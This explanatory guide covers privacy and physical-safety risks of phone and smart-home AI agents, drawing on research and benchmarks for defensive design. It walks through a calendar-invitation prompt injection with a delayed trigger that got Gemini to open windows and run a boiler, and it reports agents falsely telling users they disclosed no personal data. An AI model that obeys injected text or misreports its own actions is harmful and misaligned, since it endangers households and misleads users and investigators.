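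CAPED first uses a small model on the phone to work out which app and which person or item the request involves. It then hides content according to the kind of screen, more strictly in a chat list than in the settings, and reveals only the elements that match the request. This reduced weighted leakage to 0.268 with no loss of success on the 28 tasks. On the nine tasks in Gmail, Drive and Photos, leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. On 116 ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed 64 with CAPED and 77 without it.

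Cen and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their own masks. Hiding every private element cut profiling success by 35 to 58%, depending on the model, but agents chose the correct action 15 to 20% less often. When the masks spared the elements that the task needed, agents chose the correct action only 6 to 10% less often, but profiling success fell by only 31 to 47%. The paper's abstract reports the 58% cut alongside a drop of about 8% in correct actions, but no single version of the mask achieved both.

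Masking also takes time. With CAPED, one step of the loop took 10.8 seconds on average, including 8.0 seconds for the agent's own work. If the other 2.8 seconds fall between the screenshot and the tap, a malicious app has longer to switch screens, as in the action rebinding attack. A team that adds masking should therefore check the foreground app after masking, immediately before the tap.

### Contextual integrity

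Masking and counting both require deciding which data should go where, and a label such as "sensitive" isn't enough to decide that. For example, a diner's nut allergy is sensitive, but the restaurant's kitchen should know about it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a better test. *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that data shared in one setting remains subject to that setting's norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. A data flow violates privacy when it breaks those norms, whether or not the data looks sensitive. For example, a kitchen may receive information about a diner's allergy but may not pass it to an insurer.

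To apply this to an agent, the team describes each flow by the person the data is about, the kind of data, the sender, the recipient and the condition under which it may move. A rule for the running example could read:

> The assistant may send the delivery date of the current order, taken from the shopping app, to the person the user named, if the user asked for this in the current request.

Under this rule, the assistant may not add the price, copy in Sam's partner or send Sam the date of next month's order. Ordinary code can check the recipient and the request. The content is harder to check because the model writes the message freely, so the team could have code insert the date into a fixed sentence instead. If no rule covers a flow, the assistant asks the user.

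The theory doesn't specify the norms, and these differ between households, for example on whether everybody can see the calendar. A team that writes the rules is therefore partly guessing. If the rules left too many gaps, the agent would have to ask too many questions, and users would start approving without reading. Writing the rules still helps the team notice data flows that nobody had thought of as disclosures. For example, Sam wrote to the user and had no reason to expect that a model provider would also receive the message.

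### Do phone agents notice private data, or hold it back?

Early tests measured whether a model detected private data. *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 7,138 screenshots paired with instructions. GPT-4o flagged private data in 80% of cases, while two models built to operate phones flagged it in about a third.

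These scores probably overstate how well the models recognise private data. Every case contained private data, so a model that flagged every case would have scored 100%. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, flagged nearly 80% of cases but located the private data in only 14% and named the right category in under 3%. The models are also old, and noticing private data in a picture is a different skill from leaving it out of a form.

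Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested the latter in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* They built ten Android apps that imitate services such as restaurant booking, food delivery and insurance. The apps record everything an agent types into a form, even if it later deletes the text. Under a privacy contract, the agent may freely use data marked "low" but has to ask before using data marked "high", such as a phone number. The simulated user always agrees, so the tests show what an agent chooses to ask for and disclose, but not how it behaves after a refusal.

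The researchers checked whether the agent asked for data the task didn't need, re-entered a phone number or email address in an unnecessary box such as a promotional sign-up, or filled in optional personal fields. They combined these checks into a privacy score from 0 to 1. A run passed if the agent completed the task with a score of at least 0.7.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with a privacy score of at least 0.7 |
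|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% |

Every model's score fell by at least 20 percentage points when privacy was included. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7, and the order of the top three models depends on it, but the gap between the columns is too large to be explained by the choice of threshold.

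All five models had the most trouble with optional fields. An agent that already knows the user's date of birth will fill in an empty box for it without being tricked into doing so. In the restaurant booking, the agent would give the restaurant a date of birth that nobody had asked it to share, in addition to everything already sent to the cloud in screenshots.

The promotional boxes show a weakness in the contract. Once the user has approved the phone number for a delivery, a rule based only on "low" and "high" no longer restricts sharing the same number for a coupon offer. A rule that specifies the recipient and the purpose would still restrict it.

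Agents also collect more data than they need, before they disclose any of it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 office and service tasks, all of which they could complete without accessing data outside the task's scope. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request those two fields or the patient's entire record. The share of cases in which agents collected unnecessary data ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

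These were general tool-using agents, but a phone agent that calls functions also chooses between narrow and broad requests. More capable agents tended to collect more data. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed 85.7% of the tasks, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4, and over-collected in only 20.6%, so a capable agent does not have to over-collect. Instructions in the prompt reduced over-collection only slightly, which suggests that tools should accept only the narrow request.

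#### What memory adds

Stored memory lets data from one setting appear in another. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction and later uses it to propose an appointment. The user may want the assistant to choose a suitable time, but explaining the choice in the invitation would tell every guest about the condition.

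*FORGETMENOT* (2026) shows that this can happen in a commercial product, even without an attack. When Gemini wrote and sent emails for a user, it disclosed 71% of the remembered details under test to the recipient at least once, although the conversations hadn't mentioned them. The details included a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage. The overall leakage rate was 31.9%. This was a proof of concept with one assistant, so the percentages may not carry over to others. For the running example, the simplest response is to fetch only the memory entries a task requires, and none when the assistant writes to another person.

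### Tool servers that receive too much

Tools can receive data from the agent as well as supply it, which is easy to overlook. *AgentRaft* (2026) uses "data over-exposure" for cases where an agent passes more of one tool's output to another than the user intended. An agent might read a whole file to find one figure, then put the whole file into an email.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes a filter for such calls and includes 90 hand-written scenarios in areas such as health care, travel and finance. About 61.6% of the personal data in these scenarios is labelled as unnecessary. The researchers deliberately included excess data, so this figure applies to their test set and not to the traffic of real agents.

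In the running example, the boiler tool needs a temperature and a time. If its developer has added an optional field called "reason", the model may well fill it with "the user gets home at six and Sam is visiting". This reveals to the home platform Sam's visit, the user's working hours and when the house is empty. The team can leave that field out of the tool's description, and the assistant's code can reject any value the tool doesn't need.

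The position of such a filter determines which calls it can check. With the Model Context Protocol, the application that runs the agent passes each call to the tool server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protocol's risks, treats this application as the place to enforce policy. It also warns that a tool with too broad a scope can return private data, which then enters the model's input and logs. A filter on the phone can't cover calls made from the provider's cloud (crossing 7), so for those the team has to rely on the provider's settings or switch the tools off.

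Add-on packages need the same scrutiny. *SkillPrivus* (2026) studied 563 public "skills", sets of instructions and code that extend an assistant. One skill, for asking questions about Apple Health data, contained instructions to send health questions to an outside company that its description didn't mention. Its author may not have meant any harm, and the skill otherwise worked as described, so a team that checked only whether it worked would have approved it.

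### The three conditions for theft

The leaks described so far need no attacker. For someone to steal data through an agent by injection, three conditions have to hold together:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent takes in content that the attacker can write.
- The agent has a way to send data to a place the attacker can read.

The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The table checks each tool of the running example against it.

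| Tool | Private data | Content from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, read only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calendar, read only | Yes | Yes, in invitations | No |
| Notification access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screen reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shopping app | Yes, address and orders | Yes, reviews and descriptions | Yes, questions to sellers and gift notes |
| Messaging app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
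| Lights, boiler and windows | Yes, signs of who is home | Only if others can name devices or set status text | Barely, though anyone in the street can see a light |
| Assistant's memory | Yes | Yes, if a stranger's text found its way into a note | No |
| Provider's web search | Whatever the model puts in the query | Yes | Yes, in the query or the address it opens |

Only the shopping and messaging apps meet all three conditions alone, but a task can also meet them by combining tools. A stranger's email can contain the instruction, a notification can contain the login code, and a web search can send the code out. The team could therefore approve each tool separately and still ship an assistant that leaks login codes. Limits on which tools a task may combine are part of choosing controls.

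An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, though teams tend to classify web access as reading. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of browser agents, describes a scenario in which an agent that knew the user's subscription tier opened the help page for the Premium plan. The website's owner could tell from the logged request which plan the user had, even though the agent had typed nothing and submitted no form.

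In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with such leaks, the agent then told the user it had disclosed no personal details. The Premium agent said it had used the plan's name only internally. An agent's account of its own behaviour is therefore poor evidence for users and investigators. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) recommends checking the channels directly: queries, the values passed to tools, reasoning traces, messages between agents, and memory.

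A tool that passes this test may still be dangerous, because an attack that opens a window needs no private data and no way to send data out.

### Where the model runs

Much of the excess data in the inventory ends up in the model cloud. A team may try to fix this by moving the model or sealing the server it runs on, but each option protects a different party.

Some of the options rely on attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has started. The other side checks that this is the software it expects before sending any secrets.

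| Where the model runs | What it protects | Against whom | What attestation proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone | The user's data | The model's provider and anyone on the network | Usually not used, since the data stays on the phone |
| Ordinary cloud | Data on its way to the server | Anyone on the network | Nothing about the software; a certificate shows only which server answered |
| Protected cloud | The user's data during processing | The cloud's operator, its staff and intruders | The server runs a known version of the software |
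| AgenTEE | The model, the agent's code and the apps' secrets | The phone's operating system and the other companies involved | Each part is the software that its owner expects |

Keeping the model on the phone removes the cloud column from the inventory, except for whatever the agent's tools send out. It also puts the model within reach of anyone who controls the device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes how attackers can extract a model from an app, or alter it and put it back so that it misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. Phones also can't yet run the most capable models, which is why many agents send screenshots to the cloud.

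The running example uses an **ordinary cloud** service. Encryption protects the data on the network, but once the data reaches the provider, the user depends on the provider's contract and on how long it keeps logs.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute aim to process data on cloud servers without letting the operator see it. In Apple's design, the phone encrypts a request so that only servers running software Apple has published can read it, and those servers are meant to keep nothing after they reply. Google says outside experts audit key parts of its system.

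A team should check which features Private AI Compute covers. Google lists it among the technologies that protect background data for proactive features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions unprompted. Google says many other Gemini Intelligence features use the same infrastructure as its existing products. It does not promise in that description that a screenshot taken during app automation goes to a protected server.

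**Isolated hardware on the phone.** *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) places the agent, the model and the apps the agent uses in separate virtual machines on one device. The processor prevents the operating system from accessing each machine's memory. Before a company sends its model or code to the device, it checks a signed attestation from the virtual machine that will receive them. The virtual machines also check one another before they exchange data.

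The design mainly benefits the companies. It assumes that users trust their own phones, and it protects model weights, prompts and access keys from the phone's software and from the other suppliers. Users may also benefit indirectly, because keeping an agent's prompt hidden makes it harder for attackers to write a successful injection.

AgenTEE is also not ready for commercial use, because it needs an Arm processor feature that no commercial chip yet offers. Abdollahi and colleagues instead used a prototype on a small development board. Isolation made complete queries at most 5.1% slower than in ordinary processes, but a query to a small Llama model took 278 seconds even without isolation, and 290 with it. The researchers expect phones to be much faster, and the percentage slowdown could differ on chips that have the feature.

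None of these arrangements stops an agent from sending data out after an injection. Suppose the assistant's model ran in a protected cloud, and an email from a stranger contained an instruction to forward the user's latest invoice. The phone would check the server's attestation and confirm that it was running the right software. The server would process the email in sealed memory, where its operator couldn't see it. The model would then return a command to send the invoice, and the assistant would carry it out through the messaging app, over an encrypted connection, using the user's account.

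Attestation identifies the program that produced a command, but not who wrote the text that prompted it. Moving the running example to a protected cloud could let the team shorten the "30 days" entries in the inventory, but it would not change any "yes" in the table of the three conditions.

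## When the agent's output moves something physical

Some harm comes from actuation, a change in the physical world caused by a command, so the data inventory won't reveal every danger. To find the physical dangers, the team traces every route from the assistant's output to a motor, a heater or a lock.

### Three routes from the phone to a device

On the **platform route**, the assistant calls a tool that sends the command to a home platform. The platform passes it on to the device, usually through its own cloud. The assistant in the running example controls the lights, boiler and windows this way (crossings 8, 9 and 10).

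What an agent can do on this route depends on the interface it uses. Home Assistant, an open-source smart-home platform, has an interface that limits language models to set types of request on devices the owner has exposed. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, decided against it because it excluded all administrative tasks. Their agents used the platform's general web interface, which also manages the home's automations. That access makes sense for an agent meant to repair a faulty set-up, but it also lets the agent change the rules that run when nobody is giving commands.

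On the **direct route**, the phone connects to a robot or drone over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth without going through a cloud service. A drone pilot in a field with no internet connection needs this. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes control apps that switch between cloud and local connections depending on the network. When the connection is local, the app on the phone stores the credentials, opens the connection and builds the command, so no server can block it.

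On the **screen route**, the agent opens the companion app for a lock, a car or a medical device and taps the button a person would tap. The app then sends the command over its own connection, under the user's account.

| | Platform route | Direct route | Screen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical devices | Lights, boilers, motorised windows | Robots, drones | Door locks, cars, insulin pumps |
| What the agent produces | A tool call with named values | A command for the phone to send over the local link | A tap at a point on the screen |
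| What can refuse it before it reaches the device | The assistant's code, the home platform | The code on the phone | The assistant's code, the companion app and its servers |
| What the assistant can easily log | The device and the value | The command | Coordinates and a screenshot |

### Why an ordinary tap is enough

An agent that operates apps by touch can control a physical device through its app, without a dedicated tool for the device. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) prints the instructions for one such model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. Its actions include opening an app, clicking a point on the screen, and pressing and holding a point. None of these actions is specific to locks, but the agent may be able to unlock a door just by opening the lock's app and clicking its main button.

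An agent can move anything that its tools or the buttons in installed apps control. A team that reviews only a shopping assistant's tools might find none with physical effects, but the assistant could still unlock the user's car if the car maker's app is on the phone. The assistant can also affect more devices each time the user installs another companion app, even if the assistant itself doesn't change.

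Some apps require authentication before they trigger a physical action. A smart lock's app may require a fingerprint, which the agent can't supply, or a PIN, which the agent might have in its memory. These checks differ between apps, and the app's maker can remove them in an update, so the team has to test them.

In the running example, the assistant is supposed to tap only in the shopping and messaging apps. But the accessibility service lets it tap in almost any app, so only the team's own code enforces this restriction, and the action rebinding attack could bypass it. The team's list of apps that can move something physical should therefore also record what each app requires before it moves anything.

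### What physical effects add to a threat model

Reversing a command doesn't always undo its effects. The assistant can quickly close a window it has opened, but that won't recover anything a burglar took while it was open. For each physical command, the team should record how to reverse it and which effects would remain.

The harm also depends on the state of the world. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, note that an order to move forward may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. *MADRA* (2025), a study of planning for household robots, describes hazards that come from combinations, such as metal in a microwave or an electrical appliance near water. A chatbot's filter can recognise some harmful requests from their wording alone, but the words "open the bedroom window" don't show whether a child is leaning on the glass.

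Physical effects also reach bystanders. When an agent moves a window, the user's approval doesn't make the movement safe for a guest standing under it. The guest didn't install the assistant and can't see the confirmation on the user's phone.

The effects may also happen when nobody is present. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, point out that a user who is away might take hours or days to notice that someone has switched on the boiler. The assistant may not notice either. *HomeLoop* (2026), which presents a simulation for testing agents that coordinate robots and home devices, notes that an agent without a robot or a camera learns what a device reports but can't look for the cause. It might learn that a window has stopped halfway but not what stopped it.

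Conditions in the house can change before the model responds. *HomeLoop* cites an experiment in which simulated hazards kept spreading while the agent was choosing its next action. GPT-4 was the strongest agent when the simulation paused for it, but without the pause it did worse on average than a policy of fixed rules. Newer models may respond faster than GPT-4, but a model in the cloud still depends on a network connection that a thermostat doesn't need.

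### The calendar invitation that opened a window

In the calendar attack that preceded Yair's work on notifications, Nassi and colleagues showed how a stranger's text could control a home through the platform route. They tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

Gemini used one model, called the orchestrator, to plan each request and pass parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, mail, Google Home and other services. Google had separated these agents with two rules: only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent shared its output with the orchestrator but kept the rest of its context private. These rules should have prevented a malicious calendar entry from starting the Google Home agent, but the attack started it anyway.

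1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Under permissive settings, the event appears in the user's calendar before the user responds. Stricter settings can limit this to known senders, but that doesn't exclude a colleague or a former friend.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator starts the calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles. The attacker's text is now in the orchestrator's context.
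3. The text doesn't ask for immediate action. It asks the orchestrator to use Google Home after the user's next ordinary reply, such as "thank you".
4. Gemini presents the events, and the user thanks it. The orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, which operates the device.

The calendar agent didn't break the rule, because it never started another agent. The orchestrator did, and the rule allowed this regardless of whose text had led it to do so. The delay also separated the invitation from the command, so a check of only the latest message would have found a "thank you".

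With invitations of this kind, the researchers opened the windows of an apartment, switched on its boiler and controlled its lights. The paper describes turning the lights on, but the project's website describes turning them off, and the instructions printed for the lights repeat the window command. There are videos of the demonstrations but no success rates, as with the later notification attack.

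The same paper covers 14 scenarios, including some that used Gemini to launch other apps on an Android phone. In one, Gemini opened Zoom, which used its existing camera permission to stream video of the user. An assistant that can only launch apps may therefore still gain the use of their permissions.

#### What Google deployed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement sent to them on 26 June, Google described the following measures:

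- **Confirmations:** Gemini asks for explicit approval before more kinds of risky operation, including device control and actions that cross between apps.
- **Links:** Google improved the detection of suspicious web addresses, which Gemini then removes.
- **Injected text:** A content classifier filters out malicious instructions, with further defences against instructions inside content that the user provides.

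Google tested these measures by rerunning the researchers' prompts and many variations. In its statement, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of them working.

The delayed trigger no longer worked when Yair retried it for his notification attack, but the attack bypassed the confirmation step, Google's most direct protection for physical devices.

The running example would be easier to attack this way, because a single model reads the calendar and chooses the window command. The invitation would arrive through the calendar tool (5) and go to the model cloud (6), and the command would leave through the home platform (8). The team's code should treat a conversation as containing a stranger's text for as long as that text, or a summary of it, remains in the model's input, because the text can trigger a command in a later turn than the one in which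 it arrived.

### The same command by mistake

A window motor receives the same command whether an attacker planted it or the model misinterpreted the user's request. For each physical outcome, the team should therefore list both the attacks and the accidental errors that could cause it.

| Outcome in the house | Through an attack | Through a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A ground-floor window opens while the house is empty | An invitation's hidden instruction takes effect after the user has left | The user says "let some air in" before going out, and the model opens every window an hour later |
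| The boiler runs all night | A message makes the assistant switch it on | The assistant schedules the start but not the end |
| The stair lights go out while someone is on the stairs | Someone replays an old "lights off" command | The user says "turn everything off downstairs", and the model includes the stairs |

Scheduling mistakes deserve particular attention. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In control tasks, a model had to change the right devices and leave the others as they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 85.2%. No model scored above 70.7% in either of the two test settings on tasks that involved setting up automations triggered by a time or a sensor.

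"Have the house warm by six" is a request of this kind. Failure isn't necessarily dangerous, since the house may just stay cold, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that an assistant's success with immediate commands does not reliably predict how well it will schedule the boiler.

Requests that combine several instructions are also difficult. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose their test cases from the hardest category of HomeBench, an earlier benchmark. Requests in this category mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices, and the best model in HomeBench's original tests succeeded on only 38% of them. If a user asks for four changes at once, the agent may make only three and could, for example, leave a window open.

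Attacks and mistakes differ in timing and persistence. A mistake would coincide with a burglar's visit only by chance, but an attacker can choose an evening when the house is empty. The attacker can also send the same invitation to thousands of people and try again after a failure, so a safeguard that stops a single wrong command may fail against someone who keeps repeating it.

### Apps that control robots and drones

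On the direct route, an attacker may not need the agent at all. Li and colleagues studied whether robot apps protect the commands they send. They examined 507 Android apps for drones, wearable devices, and cleaning, service, educational, industrial and agricultural robots, collected from app markets and the AndroZoo research archive. They included only apps that actively control a device, excluding manuals and simple dashboards.

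They converted each app back into readable code and removed most general-purpose libraries. An automated scan then searched the rest for five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Why it matters for a device |
|---|---|
| Outdated algorithm | An attacker may be able to break the protection |
| Unsafe settings | A sound algorithm may still reveal patterns in the data |
| Predictable random numbers | An attacker may be able to guess a key |
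| Secret stored in the app | Anyone who downloads the app can extract the secret |
| Unencrypted or unchecked connection | Someone on the network can read or replace commands |

The scan produced 12,975 findings, about 26 per app, though a small group of apps had a disproportionate share. Outdated algorithms and insecure connections were the most common faults. Insecure connections were a particular problem in apps for drones and educational robots, while apps for cleaning and service robots more often used outdated algorithms.

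The total counts scan findings, not ways to take over a robot. When the researchers checked 244 findings by hand, they confirmed 197, or 80.74%. The figure was 64% for wearable devices, where the scan often misjudged mature third-party code. The check didn't measure how many faults the scan missed, and a confirmed fault may not be exploitable. The researchers attribute the faults to the need for fast responses, offline use and old software kits. This is plausible, but scanning finished code can't show why the developers wrote it that way.

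#### From a faulty app to a moving robot

The researchers also describe an app for a service robot that contained the private key meant to prove the app's identity to the robot. An attacker on the robot's network could extract the key and pose as a legitimate app. Another app, for a robotic arm, sent its commands unencrypted, so someone on the same network could inject a command for an unsafe movement.

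The third case involved a four-legged robot from Unitree Robotics. During set-up, the app sends the home's Wi-Fi password to the robot, encrypted with a key that is the same in every copy of the app. Someone within radio range during set-up could capture the exchange, decrypt the password with the key from their own copy and join the home network. The researchers then injected commands that could make the robot collapse or stand up. Unitree acknowledged the fault and began working on a fix.

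#### The assumption that cloud and device are sound

Li and colleagues assume that the cloud service and the device's internal hardware are trustworthy. This lets them attribute the faults they find to the app, but it leaves out broken firmware, stolen cloud accounts and insecure updates. The study therefore can't show that the app is the weakest part of the system, although they call mobile apps the most fragile trust boundary in their conclusion.

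The Unitree robot may have been "sound" in the sense that it worked exactly as its designers intended, but it still accepted forged commands because they used the expected key. The design relied on a secret that every copy of the app contained.

The running example uses the platform route, so the results don't apply to it directly, but the link between the home platform and a cheap window controller (9) could have the same faults. An attacker who exploited such a fault would bypass the model, its prompt and any confirmation on the user's phone, so the team can't address this threat by improving the assistant.

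### Limits that the device enforces itself

A limit built into a device can restrict commands from the home platform, the companion app or an intruder on the Wi-Fi, because the device itself carries them all out. For example, a heater can switch off at a maximum temperature, and a window motor can stop when it meets resistance. The device has to enforce the limit itself, without waiting for approval from the phone or the cloud.

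Suppose an attacker or a mistaken model switches on a house's 3 kW electric boiler for eight hours. The boiler uses up to 3 kW × 8 h = 24 kWh, or less if its thermostat switches the heating element off for part of that time. A one-hour limit in the boiler would cap this at 3 kW × 1 h = 3 kWh, whatever the model outputs.

This cap works only if a new command can't restart the hour. Otherwise, an attacker could resend the command each time the boiler switched off.

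| Rule in the boiler | One "on" command, eight hours | An "on" command every hour, eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 24 kWh | 24 kWh |
| One hour per command | 3 kWh | 24 kWh |
| One hour in any eight hours | 3 kWh | 3 kWh |

The boiler should limit only the extra heating requested by remote commands, so that its own thermostat can still keep the rooms within the safe range. If the limit applied to all heating, the house could fall below the household's 15 °C minimum on a cold night.

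The limit is also useless if the agent can change it through the same route it uses to control the boiler. If the boiler's companion app has a setting for the maximum running time, an agent that can use the app can raise the maximum before switching the boiler on. Changing the limit should require someone to be at the boiler, and a software update shouldn't be able to remove it unnoticed.

### The Device Context Protocol

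Many devices run on chips with very little memory and weren't designed for commands from a language model. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a format for describing what such a device accepts and a program that checks each command before sending it. The design assumes that a model will sometimes send a wrong command, with or without an attacker.

Each device has a manifest, a file that lists its commands and the type, unit and permitted range of each value. Yang gives the example of a model that is asked to raise the temperature to 72 and sends that number to a device that expects degrees Celsius. The model can find the correct unit in the manifest, and if it sends 72 anyway, the checking program can reject the value as long as the permitted range excludes it.

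Each command also requires a capability, such as permission to unlock a door. The model's session has a signed token that lists its capabilities and expires after a set time. The Bridge, a program on a host computer, checks the token and the command's name and values before anything reaches the device. For commands that support it, the Bridge can request a dry run, in which the device returns a predicted result without changing anything.

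#### The test on a smart lamp

Yang tested the Device Context Protocol on a smart lamp with tools for setting its brightness, changing its text label and rebooting it. Five models produced 675 usable calls in response to adversarial prompts in six categories. Yang then ran the calls through the protocol's checks and those of three alternatives, including the ordinary Model Context Protocol.

| Kind of attack | Calls | Refused by the Device Context Protocol | Refused by the Model Context Protocol |
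|---|---|---|---|
| Using a capability the session lacks | 138 | 138 (100%) | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 160 | 125 (78%) | 2 (1%) |

The new protocol refused only 11% of calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the confused-units category, mostly because the models had already corrected the values. For example, when a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, they usually sent 100.

The 100% result follows from the set-up, because the session had no permission to reboot the lamp and the Bridge therefore refused every reboot. In the running example, the user wants the assistant to open windows, so its token would have to allow this. A window command triggered by a calendar invitation would have a valid name, a permitted value and the right capability, so the Bridge would pass it on.

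The 78% figure also calls for caution. In 153 of the 160 injection calls, the model only copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. In the other seven, it tried to reboot the lamp. In an earlier run, the protocol refused 30% of the injection calls. Yang then added rules for the length and pattern of text, which raised the figure to 50% on the same calls. The 78% comes from the later, larger set, though the caption of the paper's chart still gives 50%. Yang therefore tested the rules against the same kinds of attack that had helped to shape them.

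An OpenAPI description, a common format for web services, did as well as the new protocol in this test when it included the same kinds of limits. The advantage of Yang's design is its small size. It adds 0.6 KB of working memory and 27.6 KB of stored code to the device, more than the original target of 16 KB but far less than a typical web service needs. The checks added no measurable delay.

#### Where the checks sit

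The Bridge's checks happen before messages reach the device. Yang calls the Bridge the only trust boundary, and the device treats every message it receives as already approved. This keeps the device cheap, but anyone who can send it messages directly avoids the checks. An optional authentication code lets the device reject messages that don't come from the Bridge. A companion app with its own connection to the device would also bypass the Bridge.

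The protocol also doesn't yet limit how often a model may repeat a command. A manifest could restrict each boiler command to one hour, but it couldn't restrict the boiler to one hour in any eight. The boiler would still need its own timer to keep the total at 3 kWh.

### What a device's limits cannot judge

A device can limit how far, how fast or how long it acts, but it usually has no information about why someone wants the action or what is happening elsewhere in the house. The household's five safety goals show where this matters.

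| Safety goal | What the device can enforce | What it can't determine alone |
|---|---|---|
| No window moves with a person or pet in its path | The motor stops when a sensor detects an obstacle | Whether someone is about to lean out |
| Ground-floor windows stay shut while the house is empty or everyone is asleep | A maximum opening or a manual lock | Whether anyone is home and awake |
| Rooms stay between 15 and 23 °C in the heating season | The thermostat controls the boiler within this range | Whether its temperature reading represents the whole house |
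| Stair lights stay on while someone is using the stairs | A motion sensor overrides the "off" command | Whether someone is standing still, out of the sensor's view |
| Manual controls work when the phone, network or model fails | The switches connect directly to the devices | Whether the person in the house can reach and use them |

*PromptShield Home* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell apart situations that differ in one important fact. Its 19 recorded scenarios include pairs such as an empty room and an occupied one, or a real fall and a yoga pose. The command to the device could be the same in both versions, so a limit would have to allow it in both or block it in both, unless the device received the differing fact from a sensor or another system.

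Devices can also cause a problem together while each stays within its own limits. If the boiler heats for its permitted hour while the windows are open, the house wastes energy and may still get cold. Neither device can prevent this without information about the other. The home platform could apply a rule that covers both, but the rule would then depend on the platform and its network.

A ten-minute limit on opening a window may be long enough for a burglar to climb in. A shorter limit would reduce this risk but make the window less useful for airing a room. At some point the team has to decide whether the assistant should open that window at all.

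Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't prevent harm caused by inaction. An insulin pump's maximum dose can prevent an overdose, but it doesn't help if the agent never requests a dose the user needs. In the house, a one-hour limit on extra heating won't warm the rooms if the assistant misses the request, so the thermostat has to maintain the minimum temperature without waiting for a command.

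## Rating the risks

The assistant's team now has more threats than it can deal with at once, from a burglar's calendar invitation to a boiler that starts at the wrong time, so it must decide which to address first. Nassi and colleagues ranked their own attacks on Gemini with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. The method combines a score for the damage an attack would do with a score for how easy it would be to carry out.

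### Impact, likelihood and the matrix

The analyst rates a threat's impact on four scales and keeps the highest result.

| Impact | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on the user's mental health | Non-sensitive data leaks |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Significant effect on mental health, or a negligible one on the home | The attacker learns the user's neighbourhood or town |
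| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to reverse | Change in the home that could lead to more harm, such as a burglary | Important data leaks, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | The user loses a capability, such as an account | Possible threat to life | Emails or passwords leak, or someone records the user live |

To rate likelihood, the analyst scores each of six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and averages the scores.

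| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | One GPU or server | Cluster of GPUs | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | Layperson | Computing graduate | AI specialist with a PhD | Group of specialists |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Public information | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant works inside |
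| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | A frequent request | An unusual request | Extensive help from the user |

A matrix then turns the two results into a risk.

| Likelihood (mean score) | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 or more) | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
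| Likely (1.8 to under 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to under 1.8) | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to under 1.2) | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (under 0.6) | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

Almost all the attacks on Gemini have the same likelihood score. A computing graduate with a laptop can prepare one in less than a day and send it at any time, using only the user's email address. The attack then relies on the user making a common request, such as "read my emails". The scores, in the order of the table, are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, with a mean of 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. Phishing scores lower because the user has to follow a link and type in their details, which reduces the user interaction score to 0 and the mean to 13 ÷ 6 = 2.17.

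| Threat | Mean | Likelihood | Highest impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 2.5 | Very likely | Critical (privacy) | Critical |
| Switching on the boiler | 2.5 | Very likely | Moderate (safety) | High |
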